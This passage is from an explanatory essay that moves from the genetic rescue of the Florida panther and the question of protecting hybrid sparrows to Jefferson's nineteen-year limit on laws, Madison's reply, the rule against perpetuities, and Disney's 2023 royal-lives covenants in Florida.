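Other changes since 1995 could have helped the panthers too. But Onorato and colleagues also found that mixed panthers had fewer of these defects than panthers with almost entirely Florida ancestry, which is hard to explain without the Texas genes. The growth in numbers also makes it hard to defend the view some scientists had argued for, recounted in *Why Not the Best?*, that the defects did little harm and the panthers did not need outside genes.

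Managers had aimed for about 20 percent Texas ancestry in the panthers, but later generations averaged 44 to 52 percent. Aguilar-Gómez and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 29 panthers born after the release and found no region where Texas genes had completely replaced Florida ones.

The benefit may also be temporary. In the simulations, fitness rose after the release but fell again within 20 generations, or about 90 years, because the population stayed small and inbreeding resumed. Managers might then need to bring in more outsiders, which would further reduce the Florida share.

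The panther's recovery does not prove that hybrids would have saved the sparrow. The panthers still had breeding females, and their ancestors had interbred naturally with Texas pumas where their ranges met until the early 1900s, so the release restored earlier gene flow. The sparrow program had a few aging males and very little marsh. Surveyors in 1989 found that suitable habitat had shrunk greatly since 1981. Federal support might have preserved a captive flock of mostly dusky birds, but probably not a wild population.

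### Whether to protect the mixed descendants

Hybridizing can destroy the kind of animal that the law is meant to save. The Amistad gambusia, a small fish, came off the endangered list in 1987 because its remaining genetic material was irretrievably mixed with that of another species. Even slow mixing can have this effect. Suppose one in ten breeding panthers in every generation came from Texas. The Florida share of the population's ancestry would shrink by a tenth each generation and fall below half after seven generations, or about 31 years. Every animal might still count as a Florida panther, even as the original ancestry continued to decline.

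Hybrids can also be poorly adapted. Hill gives the example of hooded crows in northern Scotland and carrion crows farther south, whose hybrids are fertile but less fit than either parent species. Onorato and colleagues have found no such problem in the panthers so far. Protecting the wrong animals also takes money from others. In 1992 the federal government had $50.5 million for more than 650 listed species, or about $78,000 each.

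These are good reasons to keep hybrids away from a purebred population that can still reproduce. They hardly applied to the dusky, which had no purebred females left. It could produce young only by crossbreeding, so hybrids could not dilute it, and they could not crowd it out of marshes where it no longer lived.

The strict policy could also have removed protection from animals that already had it. In 1990, genetic tests showed that some Florida panthers had Central or South American ancestry, which came from captive cougars that people had released in the Everglades in the 1950s and 1960s. Under a rule that protected only purebred animals, those panthers might have lost protection five years before the Texas females arrived.

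Fitzpatrick et al. (2015) argue that hybrids can often be classified in several scientifically defensible ways, so the choice among them depends partly on what people value. A bird that is seven-eighths dusky is of little use to someone who wants to preserve the dusky's exact genetic makeup, but it might satisfy someone who wants dark sparrows with the dusky's song in the marshes of Brevard County.

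A law could protect hybrids only once purebred animals can no longer breed with each other. This would have covered the sparrow's hybrids without exposing healthier populations to mixing. But officials would have to decide when to stop looking for another purebred mate, and if they waited too long, the animals they had could become too old to breed. In August 1980, five years after the last sighting of a female dusky, the Service was still looking for a female.

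## Jefferson's nineteen-year laws and covenants measured by named lives

The US government stopped protecting the dusky seaside sparrow's marshes three and a half years after the last purebred bird died. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should similarly lapse once most of the adults alive when it passed were dead. An old rule of English property law also ties a time limit to deaths, but to the last death in a chosen group. In 2023 a Disney-controlled board relied on that rule in a contract that could have restricted a Florida local government until about 2137.

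### Jefferson's calculation

Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, asked in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter dated September 6, 1789, whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought not, because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take what it produces without owning it outright. If a man could burden his land with debts that outlasted him, he could spend the income of several generations in advance, and the land would in effect belong to the dead.

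Jefferson acknowledged that countries make heirs pay the debts on land they inherit, but he argued that this duty comes only from a country's own laws. He said no such law governs relations between generations, which he compared to independent nations.

To find out how long a generation could bind itself, Jefferson first imagined that everyone was born on the same day, came of age at 21 and died at 55. They could borrow for 34 years at age 21, but for only one year at 54. In a real society people are born and die all the time, so he chose a single term, the half-life of the adult cohort, which ends when a majority of the adults alive at the start have died.

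He worked out its length from a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died:

- Suppose that 23,994 babies are born every year and live to the ages in the table. The society will always have 617,703 people.
- Each year, 10,675 people reach the age of 21.
- At any moment, 348,417 people are over 21.
- Half of those adults will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years.

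He did not show how he reached the last figure. Because the society's mix of ages never changes, the number of today's adults still alive in n years will equal the number of people aged 21 + n or over today. The term is therefore the n for which half of today's adults are older than 21 + n. In Buffon's society, half of the adults must have been older than 39 years and 8 months.

(The figure of 10,675 comes from *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, one transcription of the letter. Another has 18,675, which cannot be right. If that many people reached 21 each year, there would be at least 392,000 people under 21, and Buffon's society has only about 269,000.)

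Jefferson concluded that no nation could validly borrow for more than 19 years, and that every law and constitution expires after the same period. Enforcing one for longer would be "an act of force, and not of right". He hoped the limit on borrowing would also discourage wars. He also wanted copyrights and patents to last 19 years instead of 14, partly to get Americans used to the number.

One of Jefferson's examples is a king who borrows from bankers in Genoa, pays no interest for 19 years and then owes 12⅝ percent a year forever. This is equivalent to ordinary interest of 5 percent, because after 19 years of unpaid interest the debt is 2.53 times the original loan, and 5 percent of that is about 12.6 percent of the loan. The king's generation spends the money and leaves the whole cost to its successors, who in Jefferson's view owe nothing.

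### The term at today's death rates

Jefferson expected the term to vary with a country's death rates. According to CBS News' *Life expectancy in U.S. hit record high of 79 years in 2024*, a baby born in the United States in 2024 could expect to live 79 years. If everyone died at exactly 79, adults would be spread evenly between 21 and 79, and half of them would be dead in 29 years. Because some people die young and others live past 90, the actual figure is about 30 years.

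This estimate assumes that death rates stay at their 2024 level. Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026) explain in *United States Life Tables, 2024* that following a real generation from birth to its last death takes many years of records and is usually not feasible.

Under Jefferson's principle, a US law passed in 2026 would thus lapse in about 2056 instead of 2045. Longer lives let each generation bind the future for longer, but the conditions a law was meant for do not necessarily change more slowly.

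The term also fits the principle less well than Jefferson suggested. A person aged 20 on the day of the vote has no say, but must obey the law until the age of 39, or 50 with the longer term. A voter of 60 can approve a loan due in 19 years and will probably die before then. If the number of adults grew by 1 percent a year, the original adults would make up only 41 percent of the total after 19 years, and newcomers would already have been the majority for several years while living under their predecessors' laws.

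### Debts that benefit later generations

Madison answered on February 4, 1790, a few days after the letter reached him. In his reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, he called the idea "a great one" but doubted that it would work in practice.

Madison argued that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. If they use improvements that the dead made, they owe something for them. A debt that pays for repelling an invasion also benefits people born later. He thought this was perhaps true of most of the United States' debt, much of which came from the Revolutionary War.

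Suppose a town borrows $60 million for a sea wall that will last 60 years. Under Jefferson's rule, it has to repay the loan within 19 years. Ignoring interest, that is more than $3 million a year, and residents over the next 41 years pay nothing. If the town spreads the cost over the life of the wall, it pays $1 million a year. Voters are more likely to approve the wall on those terms, and later residents are better off with the wall and the debt than with neither.

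Jefferson's letter has no good answer to this. But Madison's alternative, that the living should inherit no more in debts than they receive in benefits, requires someone to value the benefits. The borrowers will usually set that value before their successors can object, and a government can describe almost any war as a service to posterity. Madison admitted that few of the burdens nations had inherited would pass his test.

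### Laws about to lapse

Most property rights depend on laws, and Madison also worried that owners would lose those rights when the laws expired, and that people who wanted to restore the old arrangement would fight those who wanted a new one. Property would lose value as the deadline approached. A farmer whose title might end in three years has little reason to plant an orchard that takes eight years to bear fruit. Madison expected clever speculators to profit from the uncertainty at other people's expense.

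Legislators could avoid this by renewing laws early. With a 19-year term, they would have to renew about 5 percent of all laws each year. That seems manageable if they can agree, but Madison doubted that they always would.

Jefferson had foreseen the objection that later generations can simply repeal laws they dislike. He replied that bribery, factions and unequal representation often prevent a majority from getting its way, so a law that ends by itself is easier to control than one that people must repeal. Madison pointed out that the same obstacles could stop a majority from renewing a law it wanted. Suppose passing or repealing anything takes 60 votes in a legislature of 100:

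| Legislators who support an existing law | If the law is permanent | If the law expires |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | It stays, against the majority's wishes | It lapses |
| 55 | It stays | It lapses, against the majority's wishes |

The choice between the two rules depends on which mistake does more harm. Jefferson's rule works well for the hereditary offices and perpetual monopolies he complained about, since few people would suffer if one lapsed by accident, but it works badly for property law because so many other plans depend on property law.

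Madison feared that revising constitutions frequently would create new factions and destroy the respect that institutions gain with age. A country that missed the deadline for renewing its constitution might also be left without a government.

### Silence as consent

Madison's own solution was tacit consent. He thought that if people could change a law and do not, we may assume they accept it. This is reasonable for an ordinary law that a simple majority can repeal. It is much less convincing for the US Constitution, because three-quarters of the states must ratify any amendment. A large majority could want a change for decades without getting it, and we would wrongly assume they consented to the existing text.

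But Madison also observed that a society can hardly do without tacit consent. Without it, the majority could not bind people who came of age until each of them had expressly accepted majority rule. Jefferson's plan has the same difficulty, because during its 19 years each law applies to people who were too young to vote for it.

New York State has a compromise between the two positions. Its constitution requires a vote every 20 years on whether to hold a convention to revise it. If voters say no, as they did in 2017, the old constitution stays in force, so nothing lapses by accident. Living voters also decide explicitly, although only on whether to begin a revision.

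### Later views of the exchange

Sloan (1993) shows in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* that writers on natural law had expressed ideas similar to Jefferson's starting point since at least the seventeenth century, and that the idea was a cliché by his time. Jefferson's contribution was to turn it into a number. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* nevertheless describes the letter as the most systematic account the founders left of what generations owe one another.

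In his letter, Madison said he would be delighted to see Congress adopt the principle as a "salutary curb" on burdens the living might impose on their successors, but he had little hope that it would. A Coursera course on Jefferson describes Madison's view more harshly, reporting that he thought the plan wildly impractical and that most later commentators have agreed.

The legal scholar Ilan Wurman uses Madison's reply to defend the authority of the Constitution today. In a video for the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, he argues that the Constitution is an improvement made by the dead, for which the living owe a debt. This extends Madison's argument, since Madison wrote about improvements when discussing public debts and gave different reasons for keeping a constitution. The extension is also harder to apply, because a town can compare the cost of a sea wall with the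 damage it prevents, while people disagree about which parts of the Constitution are benefits.

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), the political theorist Stephen Holmes defended binding the future on different grounds, arguing that a constitution can protect a third generation from the second. If a law against slavery expires after 19 years, the adults of that time can enslave people who are still children, which a permanent ban would prevent. Jefferson's rule frees each generation from its predecessors but protects that generation's successors only by limiting how long its decisions last.

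### Lives in being

English judges limited the power of the dead differently. Under the rule against perpetuities, an interest in property is valid only if it is certain to take effect, if it ever does, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when it was created, whom lawyers call a life in being. Simple cases are clear, although a legal dictionary quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction warns that the rule is "virtually impossible to decipher".

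Suppose a widow with one son leaves her farm to her first grandchild to reach 21. The son is a life in being. The gift is valid because any grandchild will be born during his life or within months of his death, which the rule allows for, and so will reach 21 in time. If she instead leaves the farm to her first descendant to become a doctor, the gift fails because that might not happen for 200 years.

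The measuring lives can be those of people with no connection to the property, so some drafters name the living descendants of a monarch. ABA Journal's *'King Charles clause' limits new board overseeing Disney World* calls this a "royal lives clause". Truth or Fiction cites a British law firm's explanation that royals tend to live longer than most people because they are rich, and that their family trees are easy to trace.

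A term measured by the lives of a large group of children tends to be especially long, because it depends on whichever child lives longest. If each of five children has a 1-in-4 chance of reaching 95, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one will.

### Disney's covenant

Disney controlled the Reedy Creek Improvement District, a local government covering 25,000 acres in and around Walt Disney World, for most of the district's five decades. Landowners elected its board with one vote per acre, and Disney owned nearly all the land. In 2022 Disney opposed a Florida law that banned lessons on sexual orientation and gender identity in early grades, and Governor Ron DeSantis set out to take over the district.

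The Central Florida Tourism Oversight District's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2023), which the renamed district filed after the takeover, states that legislators introduced a bill on February 6, 2023, to let the governor appoint the board, and passed it on February 10. It also states that on February 8 the outgoing board signed a 30-year development agreement with Disney and a set of restrictive covenants, which are lasting limits on how an owner may use land.

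The Reedy Creek Improvement District's *Declaration of Restrictive Covenants* (2023) limited the district's land to its existing and planned uses. The district had to submit exterior changes to its buildings for Disney's review, and could not use Mickey Mouse without permission. Only Disney, its affiliates and later owners of their land could benefit from the covenants, and the district could not amend them without Disney's written consent.

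The covenants were to last forever. If a perpetual term broke the rule against perpetuities or a similar rule, the royal clause would instead end them 21 years after the death of the last survivor among King Charles III's descendants "living as of the date of this Declaration". Disney may not have needed this fallback, because the rule limits how late an interest can begin and Disney's rights began at once. Another provision would end the covenants early if Disney no longer owned land within ten miles, so the district would not remain subject to a company that had left.

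The king had seven living descendants in February 2023: his two sons and five grandchildren aged 1 to 9. If the youngest, Lilibet, outlives the others and dies at 95, the covenants would end in 2137, after 114 years. They would last 99 years if she outlives the others but dies at 80, and 124 years if she dies at 105.

The headline of Fortune's *Ron DeSantis can’t empower an anti-Disney government in Florida* (2023) put the end of the covenants 21 years after "King Charles III's last descendant dies", omitting the condition that the descendant was alive on the date of the covenants. Under that condition, a great-grandchild born in 2040 would not extend the term. Otherwise, every royal birth could extend it, and the covenants might last as long as the family.

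### How the covenants ended

The new board learned of the covenants in March 2023. One member complained that they left the board able to do little beyond maintaining roads and basic infrastructure. On April 26, the Central Florida Tourism Oversight District (2023) declared both contracts void. The old board had held two hearings on the development agreement, lasting about six minutes and one minute, and had not mailed notices to the other landowners. The new board also found that the district had received nothing of value in return and that Disney had effectively chosen the people on both sides of the deal.

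None of its objections involved the rule against perpetuities. The one closest to Jefferson's principle was that a Florida local government may not sign away its power to make laws, so the old board could not bind the new one by contract. This objection applied from the day the old board signed, whereas Jefferson's limit would have ended a law only after nineteen years.

Both sides went to court but settled before a judge decided whether the covenants were valid. In the Central Florida Tourism Oversight District's *Settlement Agreement* (2024), dated March 27, they agreed to treat both contracts as void without admitting fault. The covenants had lasted less than 14 months. Schneider (2024), in *Disney and DeSantis-appointed board strike deal after years of wrangling*, quotes DeSantis as saying that the covenants "were never going to be valid". A historian of Disney World's government thought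 both sides had given in.

In June 2024 the district and Disney agreed on a replacement with a fixed 15-year term, according to ABC News' *With deal done, Disney withdraws lawsuit, ending last conflict with DeSantis*. Disney also promised to invest $17 billion in the resort over two decades.

### Half of the deaths or the last one

If the covenants had survived with their fallback term, they would have lasted almost four times as long as a law would under Jefferson's principle at current death rates.

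| | Jefferson's principle | Disney's fallback clause |
|---|---|---|
| Whose deaths count | All adults alive at the start | Seven royal descendants alive at the start |
| When the term ends | When half of them are dead | 21 years after the last death |
| Length from 2023 | About 30 years | About 114 years |
| Year of expiry | About 2053 | About 2137 |

The 84-year gap is longer than the average American life. Someone born in Florida in 2053 could die at 80 with the covenants still in force.

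Most of the gap comes from waiting for the last death. A few Americans who were 21 in 2023 will probably live past 110, so a term lasting until all of that year's adults had died would run about 90 years. The additional 21 years account for most of the rest of the gap.

The covenants' term is also harder to predict, because it depends on so few people. If all seven royals had died in a plane crash in 2030, the fallback term would have ended in 2051, slightly earlier than Jefferson's. No single accident could noticeably change the date by which half of a country's adults have died. Jefferson also calculated his term in advance instead of counting deaths as they happened, so nobody could shorten or lengthen it by affecting who lived.

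Under the royal clause, actual deaths determined when the covenants would end, but the royals gained nothing from this, and the covenants gave nobody a duty to look after them. In principle, Disney would have gained a year of control for each extra year that the last survivor lived, and the district would have gained from an early death. But to a business that discounts the future at 5 percent a year, a year of control in 2137 is worth only about a third of 1 percent of a year in 2023, so in practice neither party stood to profit from protecting a royal child or from harming one.
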